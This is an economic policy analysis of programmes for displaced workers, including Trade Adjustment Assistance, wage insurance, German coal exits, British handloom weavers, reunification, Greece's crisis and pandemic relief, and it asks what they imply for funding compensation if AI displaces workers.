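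| Scheme | People | Money per person |
|---|---|---|
| TAA, 2009–2022 | 341,311 participants | $27,000 |
| TAA wage insurance, 2009–2021 | just over 30,000 recipients | $5,600 |
| European fund, 2007 to early 2020s | about 170,000 workers | €4,000 |
| German early-retirement allowance | about 20,000 lignite workers | €250,000 |
| German aid to coal regions | the same 20,000 | €2 million |

The last two rows divide the budget by the number of jobs in the industry, so they show how much the country was willing to spend rather than what anyone received. The allowance also covers staff at hard-coal plants, and lignite workers who find other jobs before 58 will get none of it. The regional money pays for things everyone in the region uses.

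Generous payments did not always go where they would do most good. The Berlin climate institute MCC, in *Coal power companies to profit from early-retirement programme* (2019), argued that employees would gain little from the early-retirement allowance and companies would gain more. Haywood, Janser and Koch (2021), in *The Welfare Costs of Job Loss and Decarbonization*, used German employment records to estimate how much workers lose over a lifetime when they lose a coal job. Unemployment accounted for a small part of the loss, and most of it came from lower pay and less secure work afterwards. Early retirement avoids those losses only by ending the worker's career. They estimate that wage insurance for coal workers who moved to other jobs would remove 80% to 99% of the loss at reasonable cost.

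### Proving that AI took the job

Although TAA's investigators could demand a firm's confidential records, they still had to use a great deal of judgement to tell the effects of trade from those of new machines. Hyman found that some investigators approved many more petitions than others did within the same industry, so workers with equally good cases could get different decisions depending on which investigator handled their petition.

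Job losses would be harder to attribute to AI than to imports. Shipments from China pass through customs, so an official can compare them with an American factory's sales. But an insurer might cut 200 claims handlers in the same year that it buys AI software, loses customers to a rival and moves some work to India. An official could not say with much confidence which of those jobs were lost to the software, and the firm's managers may not know either.

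Members of Congress have proposed collecting evidence on which layoffs AI causes. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, a bill from senators of both parties, would require employers to state in mass-layoff notices when AI was a substantial factor and to estimate the share of jobs lost to it. It would also order a study of a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program". A June 2026 House draft, the *Great American AI Act* (2026), has similar sections. Neither bill would pay displaced workers. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and jobs in the year to March 2026 and questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

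Employers' statements would be weak evidence of whether AI caused a layoff. Companies filed 36% of TAA petitions, because a finding that imports were to blame brought help for their former staff and cost the companies nothing. If layoff notices were used to collect a tax on automation, firms would have a reason not to mention AI. Without such a tax, some would blame AI for layoffs caused by poor sales, since that sounds better to investors.

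The alternative is to ask only whether someone has lost a job. In 1973 President Nixon proposed replacing TAA with better unemployment benefits for everybody, and Equitable Growth now recommends that most help for people displaced by AI take this form. This approach would also avoid paying a lawyer displaced by AI more generously than a warehouse worker laid off for some other reason. But dropping the cause test is not enough, because the European fund did so and its other conditions still exclude most people. Its threshold of 200 layoffs, for example, would miss a thousand small firms that each let two bookkeepers go.

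### Who can demand payment

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) grew when presidents needed votes for trade agreements, because labour's allies in Congress repeatedly refused to lower tariffs until the government promised help for displaced workers. Unions called it "burial insurance" because they would rather have kept the factories open. After agreement on trade broke down in the 2010s, nobody had enough at stake to save the programme.

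The coal workers had more bargaining power. Germany could not close the industry without a law, and unions, companies and coal regions all sat on the commission that planned the exit. Two of the lignite states, Brandenburg and Saxony, held elections in September 2019 while the terms were still being negotiated. The industry was also small enough for the country to be generous to everyone in it. Offering 17 million displaced Americans the $27,000 that TAA spent on each participant would cost $460 billion. Matching the €250,000 per worker would take several trillion dollars.

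Firms can adopt AI without asking a legislature, so the workers it displaces have no comparable vote to bargain over. The nearest equivalent would be a vote on a law that AI companies want, such as national rules to replace state ones. Many workers would also have no union to bargain for them. In the 1960s, unions and employers set up "automation funds" to help workers displaced by new machinery, and the people running the fund at the meatpacker Armour learned from early failures how to combine moving help with retraining. Most American programmers, paralegals and analysts have no contract through which to negotiate such a fund.

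Professionals would in some respects be better placed to get help than factory workers were. The typical beneficiary of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was 51 years old, three-quarters came from manufacturing, and only 19% had a college degree, according to the Progressive Policy Institute. Well-paid graduates vote more, know how to fill in forms and can often reach a legislator or a journalist. Politicians might also have reason to fear losing their votes. Equitable Growth describes research on the 2004 election which found that layoffs caused by foreign competition cost the president's party more votes than other layoffs did, and that the effect was larger where officials had turned down more requests for TAA.

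### Speed and place

Once the law required it, investigators usually decided a petition within about 60 days. But workers often waited months or years after a layoff for their first service, because someone had to file a petition and the state then had to arrange a course. Help for whole communities was slower still. A loan scheme for places that lost jobs to Mexico and Canada after 1993 took over three years to begin paying out and had a total budget of less than $45 million.

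If AI displaced 17 million Americans in a year, officials would have to assess about sixty times as many people as TAA certified in 2010. Only a system that already pays people automatically could handle that many. The pandemic showed that governments can send money to most households within weeks if they do few eligibility checks, and unemployment insurance is the natural way to pay people who have lost their wages.

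Unemployment insurance has gaps too. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* finds that claims have not risen along with unemployment in 2026. According to another Equitable Growth column, the system also excludes many entry-level, self-employed, part-time and gig workers. In jobs exposed to AI, employment has so far fallen furthest behind among entry-level workers, so the American programme best suited to a fast response is weakest for the group showing the first signs of trouble.

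When a lignite mine closes, it is clear which town needs help, and a member of parliament represents it. But having the job losses in one place also makes them worse, because shops and restaurants lose customers and the displaced workers all look for jobs in the same area. Office work is more spread out. A displaced analyst in Chicago or Lyon would have other employers nearby, which makes adjustment easier, but no region would be visibly devastated and no local politician would campaign on the analyst's behalf.

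### Whether the help worked

Critics think TAA not only reached too few people but also did nothing for those it did reach, which would mean that governments cannot compensate displaced workers well even when they find them. The best-known evidence is a 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica for the Labor Department, which compared participants with similar people who had claimed only unemployment benefits. After four years the participants had about caught up in pay and employment, but they had earned so much less while training that Mathematica estimated the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant.

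The people in that study had lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, so many finished their courses in the worst job market in decades, while the comparison group had looked for work before the crash. The two groups may also have differed in ways the records did not show.

Hyman addressed the second problem by comparing similar workers whose cases went to stricter or more lenient investigators. The department assigned cases to investigators more or less by chance. He tracked about 300,000 people in census records. Those who trained gave up around $10,000 in pay during training, but over ten years they earned about $50,000 more than similar workers who did not train. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from being employed more of the time.

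The gain faded, though, and by the tenth year the two groups were earning the same. Hyman suggests that the skills went out of date, since the decline appeared only in states where courses were short. He estimates the return on the money at between 0% and 9.1% a year. The estimate excludes some likely savings, such as those on disability benefits, and the data leave out Michigan and Ohio.

Retraining for AI is harder, because the skills may go out of date even faster. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, find that training raised displaced workers' earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute most of the improvement to people moving into work less exposed to AI. The San Francisco Fed's version of the paper finds that workers in exposed jobs who trained for AI-intensive work gained 29% less than those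 who took more general courses. It also finds that the gains came mainly from years when employers were short of staff. A wave of automation large enough to need a national programme would probably end that shortage.

### The evidence for wage insurance

Wage insurance has the strongest results of any TAA measure. From 2009, certified workers aged 50 or over could skip the training. If they took a new job that paid less, the government covered half the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000.

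Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers who lost their jobs just after turning 50, and so were eligible, with workers who lost them just before, in a sample of 76,500 people at about 1,000 firms. Because the rules for disability benefits also change at 50, they subtracted the difference at that age among workers whose petitions had been refused. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Over four years they earned more than $18,000 extra, not counting the insurance payments, a gain of about a quarter relative to the roughly $68,600 earned by workers just under 50. The gain came almost entirely from returning to work sooner, and the jobs people took were no worse.

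The scheme more than paid for itself. If the government collects a fifth of the extra $18,000 in tax, it gains about $3,600 for each eligible worker. The average claimant received $5,600, so the tax alone covers the payments as long as fewer than about two-thirds of eligible workers claim, and many never did. The government also saves money because workers spend less time on unemployment benefits.

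This answers the claim that compensation cannot work, but only for a scheme of a certain kind and size. An earlier study of Virginia by Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) found early gains in employment but no lasting advantage in earnings. Small design details also matter a great deal. Canada's wage insurance trial required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and Germany's scheme required them to apply before they started the new job. Few people took part in either, and neither had much measurable effect. MCC wanted to open the German scheme to coal workers of all ages.

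The American scheme was also tiny. Fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims were eligible, so employers had no reason to change the wages they offered, and the extra effort of a few job-seekers hardly affected other people's chances of finding work. If a tenth of the workforce had the same insurance, some of them would take jobs that other displaced workers would have got, and employers might offer less, knowing that the government would make up half the difference from a worker's old wage.

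Wage insurance would also need new limits to cover professionals. Nobody who earned more than $50,000 in the new job could claim, so a lawyer whose pay fell from $250,000 to $120,000 would have received nothing. Even without that rule, the $10,000 maximum would have replaced about 4% of the lawyer's loss over two years. Paying half of the gap with no maximum would cost $65,000 a year for that lawyer, more than many of the taxpayers funding it would earn.

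## Whether indebted governments have paid for large transfers before

Most programmes for displaced workers have been too small to strain a national budget. Compensation for rapid automation could cost several per cent of GDP a year, and there are few precedents on that scale. In the 1830s Britain, with one of the largest debts any country has carried, compensated slave owners but gave its ruined weavers almost nothing. West Germany supported the former East Germany after 1990. Greece cut support after 2010, when private lenders stopped lending to it. In 2020 dozens of indebted governments paid out very large sums within weeks.

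### Britain's debt after 1815

Britain came out of the Napoleonic Wars with gross debt close to 180% of GDP and spent about two-fifths of government revenue on interest, according to *300 years of UK public finance data* from the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official budget forecaster. *Public Debt Through the Ages* (Eichengreen, El-Ganainy and colleagues, 2019) puts the debt ratio at 194% in 1822 and 28% in 1913.

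The OBR credits the fall in Britain's debt ratio to steady growth and the absence of major wars. The fall also required primary surpluses, which Britain ran almost every year, because the economy grew by about 1.9% a year while the real interest rate on the debt averaged 3.5% and prices were roughly flat. With a primary balance of zero, that gap of about 1.6 points between interest and growth would have quadrupled the debt ratio by 1913. Eichengreen and colleagues give the average surplus as 1.6% of GDP, but their breakdown of the fall in debt implies more than 3%.

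They explain this persistence partly by who sat in Parliament. Nearly every member owned government bonds, while most people who might have asked for public relief could not vote. Those people still helped pay the interest through customs and excise duties, which supplied 70% of government receipts in 1820–21. Parliament had abolished the income tax in 1816 and did not bring it back until 1842.

### The weavers and the slave owners

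Handloom weavers at first gained from industrialisation, because spinning machines made yarn cheap and manufacturers needed many more people to weave it. According to Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, weavers' earnings between 1793 and 1817 were nearly double what they would otherwise have been. Allen argues that these high wages made it worth developing a machine to replace the weavers. The cotton trade employed about 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820. Power looms wove 5% of Britain's cotton cloth around 1815 and 95% around 1845. Weavers' wages collapsed in the 1820s, and their employment collapsed over the next two decades.

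Two parliamentary committees investigated the weavers' distress. On 28 July 1835, John Maxwell asked the House of Commons for permission to introduce a bill, based on the committees' work, to set up boards that would fix minimum wages. *Hand-loom Weavers*, in Hansard, the official record of debates, includes the testimony of a weaver who earned 26 or 27 shillings a week in 1797 and 5 shillings and sixpence in 1834, when the working day was two hours longer. The 1797 wage bought 281 pounds of flour, and the 1834 wage bought 81.

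Charles Poulett Thomson, the minister responsible for trade, opposed the bill, arguing that no government could fix wages and that trying would make the weavers poorer. William Gillon, a Scottish member, then asked whether he would support a grant of money. Gillon said Parliament had voted £20 million to the West Indian slave owners and should vote the same for the weavers. He had also wanted a tax on machines, heavy enough that hand labour would cost no more than machine work. Nobody took up his suggestion, and the House refused to let Maxwell introduce the bill by 129 votes to 41.

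The 1833 act that abolished slavery in most of the British empire granted slave owners £20 million in compensation. This was about 5% of GDP and 40% of the Treasury's annual income, according to the Tax Justice Network (2020). More than 760,000 enslaved people received nothing, and many had to keep working unpaid for their former owners until 1838.

In August 1835, days after the weavers' defeat, the government borrowed £15 million of the £20 million from a group of bankers led by Nathan Rothschild and Moses Montefiore. It covered the other £5 million by creating more government stock. Hansard's *Loan for West India Compensation* gives the cost of the £15 million as £450,000 a year in perpetuity, plus £101,875 a year until 1860, or 3.7% a year at first and 3% later. If £20 million was 5% of GDP, the yearly charge on the loan was about 0.14% of GDP at first. Hansard records that an address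 to the King that September called the terms proof of "the stability of the public credit".

Lenders did not demand higher interest rates from Britain because of the extra debt. Yields on its main bonds fell from about 3.5% in 1835 to close to 3% a decade later, and the debt ratio went on falling. The government also never had to repay the £20 million all at once. HM Treasury's *Slavery Abolition Act 1833* (2018), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, explains that the government rolled the loan over into its ordinary bonds, and eventually into one with no repayment date. It redeemed that bond in 2015.

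Gillon's grant would have come to about £83 for each of the 240,000 cotton weavers, nearly six years' pay at the 1834 wage. Another member counted 800,000 people who lived by weaving of all kinds, and £20 million would have given each of them £25. A second loan on the same terms would have added less than 0.2% of GDP to annual spending, so Britain's debt did not make help for the weavers unaffordable.

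Opponents of a minimum wage for weavers had a stronger argument than its cost. Weaving was easy to learn, so the trade drew in anyone who had no other work. John Bowring, a free trader, argued that a legal minimum could not keep wages up while unemployed weavers would accept less, and he advised weavers to leave a trade that the power loom was steadily taking over. These are serious objections to fixing wages, but they do not apply to a one-time payment like the one the slave owners received, which weavers could have used to move into other work.

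The slave owners could demand payment because abolition needed an act of Parliament, where they had seats and allies, and because the law treated the people they held as property. Gillon told the House that a weaver's labour was property too and deserved equal protection, but the law did not treat it that way. Manufacturers could install power looms without anyone's permission. Destitute weavers could still get Poor Law relief, which parishes funded from local property taxes, but Parliament had tightened the rules in 1834 and spending fell by about a third in three years. In 1841 a royal commission on the weavers could suggest little beyond warning people to leave the trade.

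### West Germany and the east

West Germany began its large transfers to the East with moderate gross debt, a little over 40% of GDP in 1990. That July, East Germany adopted the West German mark, and its wages were converted at one to one. Few East German factories could compete at those wages. Industrial output there fell by about two-thirds within two years, and about a third of all jobs had disappeared by 1993.

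After unification, eastern Germany received far more help than any programme for displaced workers has provided. Net public transfers from west to east were about 4% to 5% of west German GDP a year through the 1990s, a larger share than the 3.6% of US GDP it would cost to replace the full wages of 17 million displaced Americans. At least half of the transfers went to pensions, unemployment benefits and other social payments. The government extended West German social insurance to the 16 million people of the east, along with short-time pay, public job schemes and early retirement, so officials did not have to decide who had lost a job because of unification.

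Chancellor Helmut Kohl suggested in 1990 that reunification would not require tax rises, but the government raised taxes the next year. It introduced a solidarity surcharge of 7.5% on income and corporate tax bills, let it lapse in 1992 and brought it back in 1995. The surcharge is the best-known part of the financing, but it raised only about 0.7% of GDP in 1995, around a sixth of the transfers. The rest came from borrowing, higher VAT and fuel duty, and above all higher social contributions, which rose from about 36% of wages in 1990 to 42% in 1998. Many economists think the higher contributions made German workers more expensive to hire and kept unemployment high in both the west and the east. A government that paid for AI compensation through higher social contributions would make it more attractive to replace workers with machines.

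Germany's ten-year bond yields rose from about 7% in late 1989 to about 9% in the autumn of 1990. The central bank then raised short-term rates to control inflation. Neighbours whose currencies were tied to the mark had to match those rates even though their own economies were weak, and Britain and Italy gave up trying in September 1992. German yields were below 6% by the end of 1993. Gross debt reached about 60% of GDP by the end of the decade. A government that started with debt at 120% of GDP could not have been as calm about a similar increase.

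The payments lasted far longer than planned. The government set up a special fund in 1990 that was supposed to meet most of the need by 1994, but the last large agreement on aid to the eastern states ran until 2019. Companies and high earners still pay the surcharge. Unemployment in the east remained about twice the western rate for two decades, partly because many older workers never found another job.

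### Greece after 2010

In 2009 Greece had gross government debt of about 127% of GDP and a deficit of about 15%. After a new government admitted that earlier figures had left out much of the deficit, lenders demanded higher interest, and the ten-year yield passed 12% in May 2010 and 30% in early 2012. Greece had replaced its own currency with the euro in 2001, so it could not tell a central bank to buy its bonds.

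Other euro-area governments and the IMF lent Greece nearly €290 billion between 2010 and 2018, more than a year of its GDP. Most of this money went to repay earlier lenders and to support banks. In return, Greece had to cut spending and raise taxes during a depression. Unemployment rose from under 10% in 2009 to an average of more than 27% in 2013.

In 2012 the Greek government cut the basic unemployment benefit from about €450 a month to €360. It paid the benefit for no more than a year, so at the worst point fewer than one in five unemployed people were receiving it. Spending on unemployment benefits stayed at roughly 1% of GDP while the number of unemployed people nearly tripled. Greece had no national minimum income until 2017. Many families lived on a grandparent's pension, and the government repeatedly cut pensions too.

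Greece's cuts did not bring down its debt ratio, because GDP in money terms fell by about a quarter between 2009 and 2013. That fall alone would have raised the ratio from 127% to about 167%. In 2012 private bondholders gave up more than half the face value of about €200 billion of bonds, but the ratio was still near 180% two years later. It fell below 150% only after a long recovery, inflation and large primary surpluses.

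The Greek case shows what can happen to people who need help after a debt crisis has begun, but not that compensation causes such a crisis, because Greece was in financial trouble before its workers lost their jobs. If bondholders decided that an AI boom was not going to pay off, a government that had promised generous support on borrowed money might have to withdraw that support when unemployment was highest.

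### The pandemic

In 2020, governments that already owed large sums borrowed more than Germany had in any year of unification. The table gives IMF figures as percentages of GDP. Extra borrowing is the combined deficit for 2020 and 2021 minus twice the 2019 deficit.

| | Gross debt, 2019 | Extra borrowing, 2020–21 | Gross debt, 2020 | Gross debt, 2022 | Gross debt, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
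| Japan | 206.3 | 9.3 | 228.8 | 227.8 | 206.5 |
| Italy | 133.9 | 15.3 | 154.4 | 138.4 | 137.1 |
| United States | 108.8 | 14.0 | 132.6 | 119.1 | 123.9 |
| France | 98.2 | 10.7 | 114.9 | 111.4 | 116.0 |
| United Kingdom | 84.9 | 15.6 | 104.8 | 97.5 | 102.3 |
| Kenya | 59.1 | 0.5 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 69.3 |
| Low-income countries | 38.5 | 1.8 | 45.5 | 46.2 | 48.2 |

The United States borrowed an extra 14% of GDP in two years, close to the total cost of the five-year loan to displaced workers, at 3% of GDP a year. Some of that borrowing covered lost tax revenue and medical costs, so the transfers were smaller. Japan and Italy, the most indebted countries in the table, had no more trouble raising the money than Britain did. Low-income countries owed the least and borrowed the least, because few lenders would offer them more, and Zambia defaulted in November 2020.

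American unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020, slightly above the rate that would result if AI displaced a tenth of the workforce and nobody found new work. Congress added $600 a week to every unemployment payment from late March until the end of July. Together with the average state benefit, this was about enough to replace the average wage. Congress chose a flat sum because many states' old computer systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's pay. Low-paid workers could therefore receive more in benefits than they had earned. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about three-quarters of eligible workers could do so, and that the typical worker's benefits were 145% of lost wages.

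Congress also extended unemployment benefits to self-employed and gig workers, who are ordinarily excluded, and sent cheques to most households. Moving so quickly made fraud easier. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, later estimated that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion of the unemployment money, or 11% to 15%.

European governments mostly paid firms to keep their staff. Under Germany's short-time work scheme, the employer cuts hours and the state replaces at least 60% of the lost take-home pay. About 6 million Germans were on it in April 2020. The employment agency could pay for the first months from a reserve of about €26 billion, built up from contributions in good years. Britain had no such scheme and created one within weeks. It paid 80% of wages, up to £2,500 a month, and supported 11.7 million jobs at a cost of about £70 billion, or 3% of annual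 GDP. Heavily indebted euro members also got help from the European Commission, which borrowed about €98 billion on the EU's own credit and lent it to 19 governments for short-time work. Italy borrowed the most.

Short-time work is a poor model for automation because it preserves jobs that will return, such as a waiter's job at a restaurant that has closed temporarily. Paying an insurer to keep a claims handler whose work software now does would only postpone the layoff, unless the firm used the time to train that person for a different job.

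### Why it was possible, and what has changed

Governments could pay such large transfers in 2020 because they could borrow at very low interest rates. The yield on ten-year US government bonds stayed below 1% for most of the year, and the German equivalent was negative. Central banks were also buying government debt on a large scale, and the Federal Reserve bought about half of the debt that the US government added between early 2020 and the end of 2021.

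Greece shows how much those purchases mattered. Its gross debt passed 200% of GDP in 2020, far above the ratio at which private investors had stopped lending to it ten years earlier, yet it could borrow for ten years at about 1%. Its finances had improved and most of its debt was now in low-interest official loans, but the European Central Bank had also made an exception to its rules so that it could buy Greek bonds.

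Lenders and legislators also expected the pandemic shock to pass. Lenders could assume that people would return to work and pay taxes again, and most people did. American unemployment was back below 4% by early 2022. Legislators could vote for benefits that exceeded wages because the benefits would last only four months.

Inflation later covered part of the cost. American consumer prices rose by 9.1% in the year to June 2022, and many economists blame some of that rise on the payments. Higher prices lowered the gross debt ratio by more than 13 points in two years even as the government ran deficits, in effect at the expense of people who held long-term bonds. Lenders remember such losses, and the ten-year Treasury yield rose above 4% in October 2022.

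In 2026 government bond yields are at their highest in decades, and central banks are reducing their bond holdings. Debt equal to 14% of GDP costs 0.14% of GDP a year in interest at a rate of 1%, and 0.63% at 4.5%. Governments would also start from a worse fiscal position than in 2020. American gross debt is 17 percentage points of GDP higher than in 2019, and the deficit is 7.5% of GDP instead of 5.8%, so the same extra borrowing as in 2020 would take the deficit to about 16%. The gap between interest rates and growth is still slightly favourable in the IMF's April projections, but it leaves much less room for borrowing than it did in 2020.

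The expectation that the shock will pass is the condition least likely to hold. Paying the $600 weekly supplement to 17 million people for a year would cost $530 billion. Adding ordinary benefits would bring the total to about $960 billion, or 3% of GDP. The United States could probably borrow that once, even at current interest rates, but displaced workers would not be waiting for closed workplaces to reopen, and lenders would want to know what would happen in later years.

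### What separates the cases

| Episode | Gross debt at the start | Transfer | Main source of money | Interest rates | Gross debt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British slave owners, 1835 | Over 150% of GDP | 5% of GDP, once | Borrowing | About 3.5%, then lower | 28% by 1913 |
| British weavers, 1830s | Over 150% | Almost nothing | Local poor relief | Unaffected | 28% by 1913 |
| Eastern Germany, 1990s | A little over 40% | 4% to 5% of west German GDP a year | Contributions, taxes and borrowing | Up from 7% to 9%, then below 6% | About 60% by 1999 |
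| Greek unemployed, 2010–2018 | 127% in 2009 | Benefits of roughly 1% of GDP a year | Taxes and official loans | Above 30% in early 2012 | About 180% in 2014 |
| American households, 2020–21 | 109% | Most of 14% of GDP in extra deficits | Borrowing, with central bank purchases | Below 1%, then above 4% | 124% in 2025 |

A government's initial debt ratio predicts little about how lenders will treat it. Britain and Greece both began with high ratios but had opposite experiences with lenders, and Germany had the lowest ratio but still paid a higher interest rate for several years.

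A country with **its own currency** has a central bank that can buy its bonds in an emergency. Greece had no such central bank in 2010, and Greece, Italy and France still depend on one that serves 21 countries. Before buying their bonds, it would have to agree that their trouble was not their own fault. That was easy to agree on in the pandemic, but it would be harder if AI displaced workers across Europe and one government had promised them much more than the others had.

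A government that borrows in its own currency still needs lenders' trust. In September 2022 the British government announced tax cuts of about £45 billion a year, less than 2% of GDP, without explaining how it would pay for them. Thirty-year yields rose by more than a percentage point within days, the Bank of England had to buy bonds, and the government withdrew most of the plan. A year of American unemployment benefits for 17 million people would cost 1.3% of GDP. Lenders would probably accept that spending more readily if it came with a tax, like Germany's surcharge, or an end date.

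Setting an end date for transfers is easier than keeping to it. Britain's compensation to slave owners was a fixed sum, so Parliament could know its cost in advance. The American pandemic unemployment supplements ended in September 2021, after jobs had come back. German aid to the east was supposed to be brief but lasted nearly thirty years because the jobs did not come back. Automation resembles the German case more closely, but there is a large difference in who could pay. West Germany had a healthy economy and four times as many people as the east, whereas AI might shrink the payrolls that fund benefits everywhere at once.

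Which groups received help has depended more on their political strength than on the state of the budget. East Germans made up a fifth of reunified Germany's population and could vote in its first election, in December 1990. The Greek unemployed could vote too, but their governments needed loans from countries where they had no vote. In March 2020, Covid-19 threatened nearly every occupation and no one could blame the people who lost their jobs, so the US Senate passed its main relief package by 96 votes to none. Unlike the weavers, displaced office workers will be able to vote. If AI reaches one occupation at a time, however, most voters will still have their jobs when the first displaced workers seek compensation, and will have to pay for it.
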